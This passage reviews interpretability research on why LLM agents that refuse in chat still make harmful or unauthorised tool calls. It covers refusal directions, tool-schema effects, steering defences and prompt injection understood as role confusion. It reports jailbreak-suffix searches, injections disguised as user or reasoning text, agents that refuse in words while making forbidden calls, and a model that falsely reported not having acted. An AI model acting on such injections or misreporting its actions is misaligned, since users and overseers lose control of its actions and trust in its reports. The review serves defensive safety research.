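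To study a defence, the experimenter would repeat these measurements with a safe tool or a checking instruction added. For the mail assistant, they would replace the states that encode the sender as unauthorised with states that encode an authorised sender, and measure how much more likely `forward_email` becomes. A larger increase with the defence than without it would show stronger coupling between the judgement and the action, provided that the copied states differed from the ones they replaced by the same amount in both conditions.

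## Refusal in conversation and refusal in tool calls

Many models refuse a harmful request in an ordinary chat but carry it out when they have tools. The weights are the same and the request is nearly the same, so comparing the two cases tests whether tools change what the model recognises as harmful or how that recognition leads to refusal. Adding tools is the opposite of a defence because it makes the model less safe, but the two explanations can be separated in the same way. The evidence suggests that tools weaken recognition somewhat and have a larger effect on whether recognition leads to refusal.

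### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two open-weight models on a simulated banking task. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and banned splitting payments to get around the cap. In one example, the model refused in chat to send $2,000, but with a transfer tool it sent $1,000 twice. Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules in chat. With the tool, it broke them or tried to in 12–85% of cases, depending on how the user framed the request. The abstract reports perfect compliance in chat for both models, but Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in up to 18% of cases. Refusing is also easier in chat, where the model has no way to send money.

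Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for refusals and forbidden tool calls in the same run. They asked six leading models from early 2026 for protected data, such as patient records. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, 219 runs contained a forbidden call and ended in a written refusal. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of the runs that GPT-5.2 ended with a refusal also contained a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

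The scored text in these cases came after all the tool results, so the model may have recognised the harm only when it saw the data, not when it chose the call. Much of the difference between models came from how often they used tools. With a neutral prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden call ranged from 21% to 80% across models, but among runs with at least one tool call it ranged only from 11% to 24%.

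### The refusal direction and the refusal score

Most attempts to explain this gap start from the refusal direction, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, identified in 13 open-weight chat models. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at the tokens between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, and subtracted one average from the other:

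r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

r̂ = r / ‖r‖

They then removed this direction from every activation x, at all layers and positions:

x ← x − (r̂ · x) r̂

The models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Later studies use the direction to give each prompt a refusal score, which is the projection of its activation h at the decision position:

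s = h · r̂

Arditi and colleagues used the same term for something else, a check for phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the output.

The name "refusal direction" is somewhat misleading. Researchers find the direction by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones, and the models refused nearly all the harmful ones, so it may combine recognition of harm with readiness to refuse. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the instruction and a separate one for refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safety training, suppressed the refusal but left the model representing the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. Refusal itself may not have a single direction, since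 *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found different directions for 11 categories of refusal.

### A higher threshold for refusing

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, added tools in stages to find out when refusals disappear. They gave eight open-weight models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a set of tasks that each come with the tools needed to carry them out. The conditions were:

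- plain chat
- a system prompt describing the model as an agent, but no tools
- visible tools, with an instruction to answer in prose
- visible tools, with an instruction to use them

The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt only | Tools visible | Told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
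| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

Describing the model as an agent made little difference. Showing it the tools accounted for 23–62% of the total fall in refusals. In a fifth condition, the system prompt also told the model to issue tool calls while the user's message still asked for prose, and that share rose to 35–88%. The researchers detected compliance in the tool conditions by looking for the harmful call, so the models were making that call even though the user had asked for prose.

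To test whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when they had tools, the researchers used both kinds of request to compute one harm direction in chat and another with tools. The chat direction separated harmful from harmless requests when the models had tools, with an AUROC of 0.758–0.913. The tool direction also separated them in chat (0.732–0.941).

Rodríguez and colleagues then compared refusal rates at equal scores on a common harm direction. In chat, the models refused most harmful requests whatever the score. With tools, they began to refuse only above a fairly sharp threshold. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest scores, refusal rates were 43–98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. They conclude that tools change how the model converts recognised harm into refusal, which amounts to weaker coupling between the two.

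The chat results may exaggerate this difference, because AgentHarm's requests are for actions that a model without tools cannot perform. The researchers excluded replies that only mentioned missing tools, but their published breakdown still implies that the models refused 23–61% of the harmless requests in chat, so some refusals of harmful requests there probably had little to do with harm either.

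Equal harm scores in chat and with tools may not mean that the model recognises harm equally in both settings. The harm directions in the two settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to 0.71, whereas two estimates from the same setting agreed almost perfectly. The researchers also measured harm at the deepest layer they examined, where the harm direction nearly coincided with the direction separating refused from obeyed requests, so the score may also reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

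Tools also lowered the harm score of 81–100% of requests in seven of the models. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that activations moved just as far along random directions, so the shift was not specific to harm. But if a later layer uses the harm direction, a lower score could still reduce refusals, no matter how far the activations moved in other directions.

Refusals with tools were also easier to break. The researchers used an automated search to find a 24-token suffix that would make the model comply. Within 40 steps, the search succeeded on every request tested on Llama-3.1-70B with tools and on none in chat. The researchers tested only 8 to 12 requests on each model, and the search targeted the opening words "Sure, here is" in chat but the harmful call with tools.

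### Whether the chat direction controls tool calls

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the refusal direction more directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in triples made up of a chat version of a request, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure to comply. They used fixed rules to decide whether a call was unsafe, for example because it requested protected health data or left out a required approval.

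The five models refused 44–76% of the harmful chat prompts. When they had tools and no added pressure, they made an unsafe call on 10–52% of the requests they had refused in chat. The researchers then removed each model's refusal direction in chat. In a separate experiment, they set a tool run's refusal score to its value in the matching chat run.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after a chat refusal | Chat refusals before and after removing the direction | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring the score |
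|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 78% → 94% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 49% → 33% | 20% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% | 68% → 33% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 66% → 100% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 71% → 59% | 13% |

The direction did not work as a refusal direction in every model, even in chat. Removing it reduced refusals in Command-R, Mistral and Llama but increased them in Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen, removing it also cut unsafe tool calls from 46.0% to 23.5%, whereas removing a refusal direction would be expected to increase them. The researchers chose the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differed most, which was more than 80% of the way through each network. At that layer, only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it has little effect on harmless prompts.

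A low score still predicted an unsafe call in all five models (AUROC 0.76–0.86), and the score was lower with tools than in chat in every model except Llama. Restoring the score to its chat value, as in the third run of a mediation analysis, prevented only 13–34% of unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, but that figure is based on a small number of unsafe calls, and in nearly all the prevented cases Gemma made no tool call.

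In every model, the patch more often stopped the call than made it safe. In Qwen, it prevented 24% of unsafe calls, with 15 points from runs where the model made no call and 9 from runs where it made a safe one. When the patched models called a tool, 80–96% of the calls were still unsafe. The direction therefore seems to affect whether the model acts more than which action it chooses. But the patch restored only one number at one layer, and the tool prompts also named specific tools, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from the tools themselves.

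### Refusing a request and withholding a call

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied a simpler decision, whether to open a web page. They gave seven open-weight models a link and asked them either to use the page for a harmful task or to summarise it. The models opened the page for 95–100% of the summaries and 8–90% of the harmful tasks. The harmful purpose evidently made the models less likely to open the page, but most of them still often did.

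The researchers then varied three parts of the harmful requests: the topic (such as a controlled substance), the operation (such as explaining how to produce it), and a detail (such as "step by step"). Replacing the operation with a neutral phrase changed the call rate by 19 percentage points on average, compared with 8 points for the topic and 7 for the detail. A model that reacted only to dangerous topics would not show this pattern. The replacements also changed the wording and how practical the request was, so the 19 points do not measure recognition of harm alone.

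In 33.6% of the harmful calls, the model refused in writing in the same turn. To test whether written refusal and the call share an internal cause, Nawal and colleagues computed a text-refusal direction from runs without tools and a call direction from runs in which the model did or did not open the page. The two directions were broadly opposite in all seven models, as expected if readiness to refuse also discourages calls.

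Steering, which pushes activations along the text-refusal direction, gave less consistent results. Compared with a random edit, it reduced the tool-call rate by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but increased it by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the other three models, call rates were too close to 0% or 100% for a useful comparison. The researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model, so these effect sizes are exploratory.

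Training a model to refuse in words can also affect its tool calls, but not reliably. In a small experiment, fine-tuning on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless replies, none with tool calls, reduced harmful calls by 20 to 62 points in three models that still opened pages for harmless requests. Two others stopped opening pages even for harmless requests, and another produced broken output.

### The format of tool descriptions

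Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, attribute more of the problem to the representation itself. On their prompts, Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. They computed a refusal direction in chat, kept it fixed, and measured how well the refusal score separated harmful from harmless requests as they added the parts of an agent's prompt. Tool descriptions caused the largest drop in this separation in every model.

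Developers usually write tool descriptions as a schema, a nested JSON structure that lists each parameter and its type. The researchers rewrote the schema as ordinary text, such as "get_weather(city, unit)" followed by a short explanation. In another version, they kept the schema but replaced its meaningful words with invented ones. The table shows the AUROC of the refusal score.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
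|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened to match the agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Agent, with schema | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Agent, with the schema rewritten as text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Agent, with a schema of invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The format caused most of the loss of separation. Rewriting the schema restored much of that separation, while removing the meaning of the schema's words made little difference.

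Pan and colleagues then subtracted the average change caused by the schema from Llama's activations. At moderate strength, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 5.0% to 47.5% and lowered harmful calls from 95.0% to 45.0%. At twice the strength, 77.5% of outputs were invalid. The experiment shows that this change in activations affects behaviour, but it doesn't establish that it does so by weakening the model's recognition of harm. A schema may also prompt the model to call a tool whatever the request, as the call template seemed to do in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Repeating the edit on harmless requests would show whether it suppresses all calls.

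### Judging safety without the schema

The same researchers built a defence called SafeKeep. The model first reads the request with the tool descriptions in plain text and judges whether carrying it out would be unsafe. If it judges the request safe, the ordinary agent runs with the original schema. If it judges the request unsafe, the software blocks tool use and starts the model's reply with a refusal. For comparison, SafeJudge follows the same procedure but keeps the schema during the judgement.

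The table averages results over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. The middle column is calculated from the published accuracy, which was measured on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests handled correctly | Prompt injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.8% | 98% | 25.6% |
| SafeJudge | 45.0% | 85% | 20.6% |
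| SafeKeep | 70.6% | 89% | 2.5% |

SafeKeep raised overall accuracy from 60.9% without a defence to 79.6%, but it mishandled about one harmless request in nine. It still did better than SafeJudge on both harmful and harmless requests, so the format mattered as well as the extra judgement. The benefit varied by model. Llama refused 72.2% of harmful requests with SafeKeep and 6.2% with SafeJudge, but GPT-5.4-mini refused fewer with SafeKeep (57.4%) than with SafeJudge (66.4%).

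SafeKeep makes the model's written judgement more accurate and then enforces that judgement in software. The agent that makes the calls still reads the original schema, so SafeKeep does not repair the agent's representation. SafeKeep's success therefore fits the claim that schemas interfere with judgement, but does not show how much of the agent's unsafe behaviour this interference causes.

### Harm recognition and readiness to refuse

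Pan and colleagues say that tools weaken refusal-related representations, while Rodríguez and colleagues say that information about harm remains. The two groups gave different names to nearly the same measurement. Pan and colleagues' "refusal direction", Rodríguez and colleagues' "harm direction" and Gupta and colleagues' refusal direction all come from subtracting activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones.

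Their results for Llama-3.1-8B are also similar. The AUROC in chat was 0.927 in Pan and colleagues' study and 0.947 in Rodríguez and colleagues'. It fell to 0.740 and 0.809 when they applied the chat direction to prompts with tools, and a direction refitted on tool prompts reached 0.834 and 0.892. Both studies therefore found that the chat direction worked less well on tool prompts and that some of the lost separation was still readable along a new direction, though one group emphasises the loss and the other what remains.

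The disagreement is over how much this loss contributes to the fall in refusals. AUROC can't resolve it because AUROC doesn't change when every score drops by the same amount. Gupta and colleagues' patch is the closest to a test because it restores the score itself. In four of five models, the patch recovered only a minority of safe outcomes, which suggests that a lower score on this direction is not the main cause of the fall in refusals. The model may still carry weakened information about harm in other directions or at other positions.

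None of these experiments cleanly separates harm recognition from readiness to refuse. A better test would measure harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal at the decision position, with and without tools. Estimating the refusal direction would require comparing harmful requests the model refused with harmful requests it obeyed. In chat, Rodríguez and colleagues could estimate such a direction for only two of their eight models, because the others refused almost everything.

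### The pull of a tool that fits the request

Tools can also encourage a model to make a call for reasons unrelated to safety. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied harmless requests for which the only available tool was useless. For example, a user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the tool searches only for Nintendo Switch games. The request still supplies values for the tool's parameters, a game title and a region.

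When given randomly chosen tools, the five models tried to call one in at most 0.16% of cases. The rate reached 41.9% when the tools were useless for the request but their parameters fit it, and rose to 90.4% when the request and the tool had four more matching details. Replacing one parameter with something the user had not mentioned reduced wrong calls by 58% in Qwen3-8B and 83% in Watt-Tool-8B.

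Liu and colleagues traced the choice of whether to call a tool to two sets of attention connections. The first tracks whether the tool serves the user's purpose and discourages wrong calls, while the second matches details in the request to the tool's parameters and encourages such calls. Strengthening the first and weakening the second lowered Qwen3-8B's wrong calls from 30.4% to 4.3%, but its accuracy on ordinary single-tool tasks also fell, from 71% to 67%.

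This bias could help explain why just showing a model the tools reduces refusals in AgentHarm, where each harmful request comes with tools made for it. The same bias would work against a model choosing a safety-labelled tool. The experiments contained no harmful requests, so it is still untested whether changing one parameter of a harmful tool would restore refusals.

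## Defences that edit or retrain internal activations

Some defences change a model's activations by design, either by adding a vector while the model runs or by retraining its weights. These edits can change how the model represents its situation or push it directly towards a different action. What an edit changes depends on which runs the experimenter compared to construct it and which tokens receive it.

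### Reading whether an action is authorised

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, built a defence from two separate parts, a readout that flags a proposed tool call and a steering vector that changes it. They developed both on CAPE-Bench, a set of simulated workplace tasks such as deploying code or exporting data. Each task has two versions that differ in one fact, such as whether an access key belongs to a colleague, and that fact determines whether a critical action is authorised.

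The readout is a linear probe on the activations after the agent has written its reasoning but before it writes the tool call. Its weights are:

w = Σ⁻¹ (μ_violation − μ_other)

The μ terms are the average activations for violating calls and for all other calls. Σ is the covariance matrix, which corrects for components that vary together. The other calls include the same critical action in the authorised version of the task, so a probe that detected only the upcoming action would fail. This probe therefore measures the situation better than most probes of agents do.

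On new tasks with four open-weight models, the readout distinguished unauthorised calls from all other calls with an AUROC of 0.941, and from authorised calls of the same action with an AUROC of 0.916. The second figure was 0.81 when the readout was tested on one of eight kinds of rule that had been left out of its training data. The readout therefore seems to track something like "this action is not authorised" across different rules.

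A language model that read the agent's reasoning did about as well as the readout (0.944 against all other calls and 0.949 against authorised ones), so this information was also available in the agent's text. Immediately after the agent read the decisive fact, its activations predicted a later violation only slightly better than chance (0.580).

### Steering the flagged calls

To build the steering vector, Fayyazi and colleagues sampled several continuations from the same point in a run and compared their average activations:

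d = mean(no violation) − mean(violation)

h ← h + α g u

The unit vector u is the average direction of d over many such points, g is the typical gap between the two groups along u, and α sets the strength of the edit. When the readout flags a call, the software discards it and the model writes that turn again with the edit applied at five layers.

Both groups of continuations start from the same context, so the facts of the situation cancel out of d. This leaves mainly the difference between committing the violation and doing something else, which suggests that d encodes the choice. It may also encode some recognition of the rule, because the averages include the agent's reasoning, and an agent that avoids a violation may have reasoned about the rule first.

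The researchers tested the defence by restarting runs just before a violation, which is why the undefended rates in the table are so high. They also restarted runs just before the matching authorised action.

| Model | Violations without steering | Violations with steering | Authorised tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 68% | 15% | 100% → 94% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 5% | 96.5% → 91.5% |
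| Muse | 38% | 17% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 63% | 94% → 92.5% |

These results come from steering every flagged call. When the software steered only one flagged turn, 70% of the violations it had prevented in Gemma-4 still happened within the next six turns. The edit had changed one choice, but the context still supported the violation. Another version steered the first flagged call and asked an approver about later ones. This cut Gemma-4's violations from 70% to 9% without losing any authorised work, but the approver is an external check, not an edit to activations.

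Steering every turn, flagged or not, did more damage. The share of authorised turns in which the agent made progress fell from 89% to 59% in Gemma-4 and from 84% to 35% in Qwen3.8. The vector may make these models reluctant to act at all, or it may make permitted actions look forbidden to them. Only the second would change how the models represent the situation, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

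A related experiment shows that a probe can predict a behaviour without revealing which edit would change it. The Muse model sometimes took an unauthorised action, asked for permission afterwards, and then reported that it had not acted because permission was denied. A probe could predict these false reports, but steering against its direction did not reduce them (79% before and 81% after). Steering with a direction built by comparing honest and false reports from the same starting point reduced them from 71% to 44%, while a random direction left them at 69%. The direction that worked was almost exactly perpendicular to the probe's.

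### Injections that look authorised

Fayyazi and colleagues then applied the unchanged readout to AgentDojo, where the attacker's instructions were signed in the user's name. At a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless calls, the readout flagged only 7% of the calls that injections caused in gpt-oss-20b, and 9% in Gemma-4, which was also instructed not to obey text in tool outputs.

Among calls to the same tool, injected calls tended to score lower than benign ones. When an injected call was paired with a benign one, the injected call scored as more unauthorised only about a quarter of the time (AUROC 0.28 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.23 for Gemma-4). The researchers had noticed this reversal in gpt-oss-20b before they planned the Gemma-4 test, and the Gemma-4 result was not statistically significant.

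They conclude that the readout tracks whether the agent believes it is authorised, rather than where an instruction came from. The agents' reasoning supports this, since gpt-oss-20b mentioned a reason for doubt before only 2% of injected calls. If the mail assistant mistakes the stranger's line for the user's request, it does not represent forwarding the invoices as breaking a rule. The failure then lies in the representation, and coupling it more strongly to the action would not help.

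Tests on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, gave a similar result. The open-weight agents mostly broke rules they had not checked. As the researchers had predicted, the readout rarely fired and the defence did not reduce gpt-oss-20b's violations. In another test, the agents took over runs in which other models had been about to break a rule. They took the forbidden action in 6–40% of cases, depending on the model, but in only 1 of 297 cases when the history also contained an explicit answer that the action was not allowed.

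To make the defence work against injections, the researchers refitted the readout on tool calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks and kept the steering vector and its strength unchanged. The positive examples were calls that carried out an injection, and the negative examples were all other calls, including those agents made after seeing an injection and ignoring it. Among calls to the same tool, the new readout reached AUROCs of 0.94 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.92 for Gemma-4. The table shows the results on 68 other tasks.

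| | Attack success without → with the defence | Benign utility without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 11.7% → 5.7% | 63.7% → 63.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.5% → 17.5% | 66.7% → 68.1% |

Refitting the readout changed what it detected, not what the model represented. The activations already distinguished injected calls, but along a different direction from the one that marked unauthorised actions. The new readout detects that the agent is following an injection, which is at least partly a fact about its choice, so it does not show that the agent knew it was under attack. The old steering vector still helped even when the agent apparently took its action to be authorised, which suggests that the vector acts on the choice.

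The new readout flagged 88% of injected calls in Gemma-4, and steering changed the action in 79% of all flagged cases. If these changes had lasted, attack success would have fallen by about 70%, but it fell by only 51%. The agent probably returned to the attacker's request in some later turns, as it did with other violations.

### Mistaking an attacker for the user

Chat models receive text inside tags that mark its role, such as user, tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models infer the role mostly from how the text sounds and what it claims to be, and that the tags have little influence. This would explain why an agent might mistake a stranger's text for the user's.

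To measure this, they put passages of web text inside each of five role tags and trained a linear probe to predict the tag from the activations. Because the passages were the same for every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. A token's "Userness" is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role. They then put real user messages inside tool tags. Userness stayed at 76–88% in four models, whereas it should have fallen to about zero if the tags determined the represented role.

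They also tested whether the represented role predicts if an attack succeeds. An agent had to summarise a web page containing a command to send out a secret file. The command was always the same, but 212 templates introduced it in different ways, for instance as text from the user or from a tool. Over 1,000 attempts, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

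Another attack imitated the model's own reasoning and succeeded in 61% of cases. The success rate fell to 10% after a different model reworded the text to remove its characteristic style. The probe's measure of how much the text resembled reasoning also fell, from 79% to 29%.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared several internal signals on successful and failed attacks. In Qwen3.6, a probe for how much the injected text resembled a system prompt distinguished successful attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.822, compared with 0.631 for failed attacks. A probe trained to detect injections did worse on successful attacks (0.637) than on failed ones (0.898). Gemma-4 showed the same patterns, although the difference for the system-prompt probe was small. The models thus seem to represent successful attacks less as injections and more as text with authority.

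### Steering the represented role

These results are correlations or come from changing the text, and changing the text may affect more than the represented role. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mogford reproduced the main findings on gpt-oss-20b and then tried to change the represented role directly, using 16 harmful questions. Steering along the probe's "reasoning" direction changed the probe's output but hardly affected attack success. At the same probe score of about 0.93, attacks in the original style succeeded 75% of the time and reworded ones 25%.

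The steering method was apparently too weak to test any direction, so this result is not good evidence that the probe measures a side effect. Mogford also steered along a direction built from successful and failed attacks, which should have changed the outcome, but this also had little effect. When Mogford pushed refused attacks towards compliance, the success rate fell from 25% to 19%.

Patching activations from the reworded text into runs with the original text lowered attack success from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size lowered it just as much. About 95% of the difference between the two styles lay outside the directions that the probe used, and the probe no longer predicted success among attacks written in the same style. These two findings still count somewhat against the role account.

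Ye, writing as charlescye, replied that the probe's directions measure the role but may not be the ones that control it, and that early steering results had not been robust. The causal argument relies instead on the templates, which left the command unchanged. Whatever they did change must therefore respond to claims about the role, vary with real role tags and affect compliance. Ye argues that anything meeting these conditions is the role or a component of it. The component could be "this text is a command" rather than "the user wrote this", but either would be a fact about the situation, and the probe measured it before the agent wrote anything.

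A later experiment on gpt-oss-20b found a direction that did control whether the attack succeeded. The experimenters introduced the same command once as the user's text and once as a tool's, then subtracted the tool version's activations from the user version's at the command's tokens. In 50 trials at each steering strength, adding this difference to the tool version raised attack success from nearly 0% to nearly 80%, and subtracting it from the user version lowered success to nearly 0%. This is the most direct evidence that the represented role influences the action, because the edit changed how the model processed the command without changing the words. However, the direction includes everything that differed in the activations because of the two introductions, which may be more than the role, and the result comes from one model.

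*CounterSteer* uses a similar edit as a defence, subtracting a fixed vector from the activations at every tool-result token while the model processes the prompt. It does not edit the tokens that the model generates. Across five models, this lowered the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% and kept at least 93% of benign utility. The edit can work only by changing what later positions take from the tool results, so it supports a representation-level explanation more strongly than Fayyazi and colleagues' steering does.

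However, the vector comes from comparing injections that the model followed with ones it resisted, so it may make the text seem less like an instruction or simply less prominent. The role itself affected whether one model followed injections but not whether another did, so role confusion may not explain every model's failures. The defence was also weaker when the attacker kept the same tool and changed only an argument. In those attacks, probes could detect the decision only as the model wrote the argument.

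### Different edits with different effects

*Activation Steering for Tool-Poisoning Defense in Language-Model Agents* shows that two edits to a model's activations can both make it more resistant to attack, but for different reasons. The study tested Qwen3-8B on attacks that hide malicious instructions in a tool's description, using the benchmark from *MCPTox* by Wang, Gao and colleagues. Each edit used a steering vector. The first vector was the difference between average activations. The second used only selected features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts.

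Both vectors could change resistance substantially, and not only by making the model refuse more often. With the difference vector, the attack often became less salient to the model. With the autoencoder vector, the model often broke out of self-reinforcing loops of reasoning. The first effect sounds like a change in how the model represents its situation, and the second like a change in how it gets from that representation to an action. But these descriptions come from reading the model's outputs, not from probes or patches.

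An attack may be less salient to a model because the model no longer represents the text at all, not because it has identified the text as malicious. In that case, the model could also miss useful information in a tool's description.

### Training the change into the weights

ALICE, the defence in *Weight-Level Defenses Improve LLM Agent Adversarial Robustness*, trains a small addition to the model's weights on pairs of attacked and clean runs. When an injection is present, the training pulls the activations at the model's output tokens back towards the user's original task. On AgentDojo with Llama-3.3-70B, ALICE lowered average attack success from 14.04% to 0.31%. Utility under attack fell from 43.9% to 41.7%.

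The training goal applies to the model's output tokens, where the model chooses its action. ALICE could meet this goal by representing the email as a stranger's text, or by representing it as before and continuing with the user's task anyway. According to memo-ozdincer's *alice-adapters*, a version trained to deny instead of redirect also made attacks very rare, but its utility under attack collapsed.

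The study reports no probes or patches that would distinguish these possibilities. A useful test would switch on the added weights only while the model reads the prompt in one run, and only while it writes in another. If the protection required the weights during reading, the defence would probably depend on a changed representation of the email. The defence would more likely change the choice of action if the weights were needed only during writing.

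The same question is open for StruQ and SecAlign, the most widely tested trained defences. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presents white-box attacks on them that exploit the model's architecture, but such attacks only test whether a defence can be broken. A search found no studies that used probes or patches to examine what training changed inside these models or Meta-SecAlign, so the evidence about how they work is mainly behavioural.

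*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign-70B on injections meant to take effect immediately and on others meant to wait for a later user message. The immediate attacks succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 18.7% without the defence. The delayed attacks never succeeded in the turn when they arrived, but 11.8% succeeded in the next turn, when the attacker's instruction was already in the conversation history and the user sent a harmless message. The model evidently either had not formed a lasting representation of the instruction as untrusted or did not use that representation when the later message arrived.

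*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) looked at cases where the undefended model had obeyed an injection. SecAlign often led the model to process the injected text properly as data, but in other cases the model ignored the text. Attack scores count both outcomes as successful defences, although only proper processing suggests that the model distinguishes data from instructions.

### When a later defence undoes an earlier one

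A developer may train several defences into the same model, one after another. *Defenses at Odds* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 144 ordered combinations of defences for safety, privacy and fairness on six small chat models. In 57 of them, the later defence achieved its own goal but weakened the earlier one. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, training the model to forget private information reversed 31% of the gain from earlier safety training, while the opposite order caused no such loss.

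They examined 11 combinations internally. For each type of risk, they found a direction, such as the average difference between harmful and harmless requests. They then restored the defended model's activations along that direction to their value before the defence, using the same kind of single-direction patch that Yu and colleagues used for the role of a text. This is close to restoring S₀ in the mediation analysis of a tool-using agent. If the restoration makes the model riskier, the defence depends partly on the change along that direction. Restoring the activations at some layers made the model riskier in all 11 combinations, although the change along that direction may account for only a small part of the protection.

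In the eight cases where the earlier defence became weaker, the later one had moved the activations back along the earlier defence's direction. In the other three, it had moved them further in the same direction. The researchers then retrained six of the conflicting combinations with a penalty on such reversals. The earlier defence no longer weakened, and the later one kept at least 97% of its gain. This result makes it more likely that the reversals at least partly caused the conflicts.

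None of these models used tools, and the study did not test prompt injection. Like the refusal direction, its safety direction may combine recognition of harm with readiness to refuse. Even when restoring a direction removes a defence's protection, this supports the view that the defence changes what the model represents only if other evidence shows that the direction encodes a fact about the situation and not the action the model is about to take.
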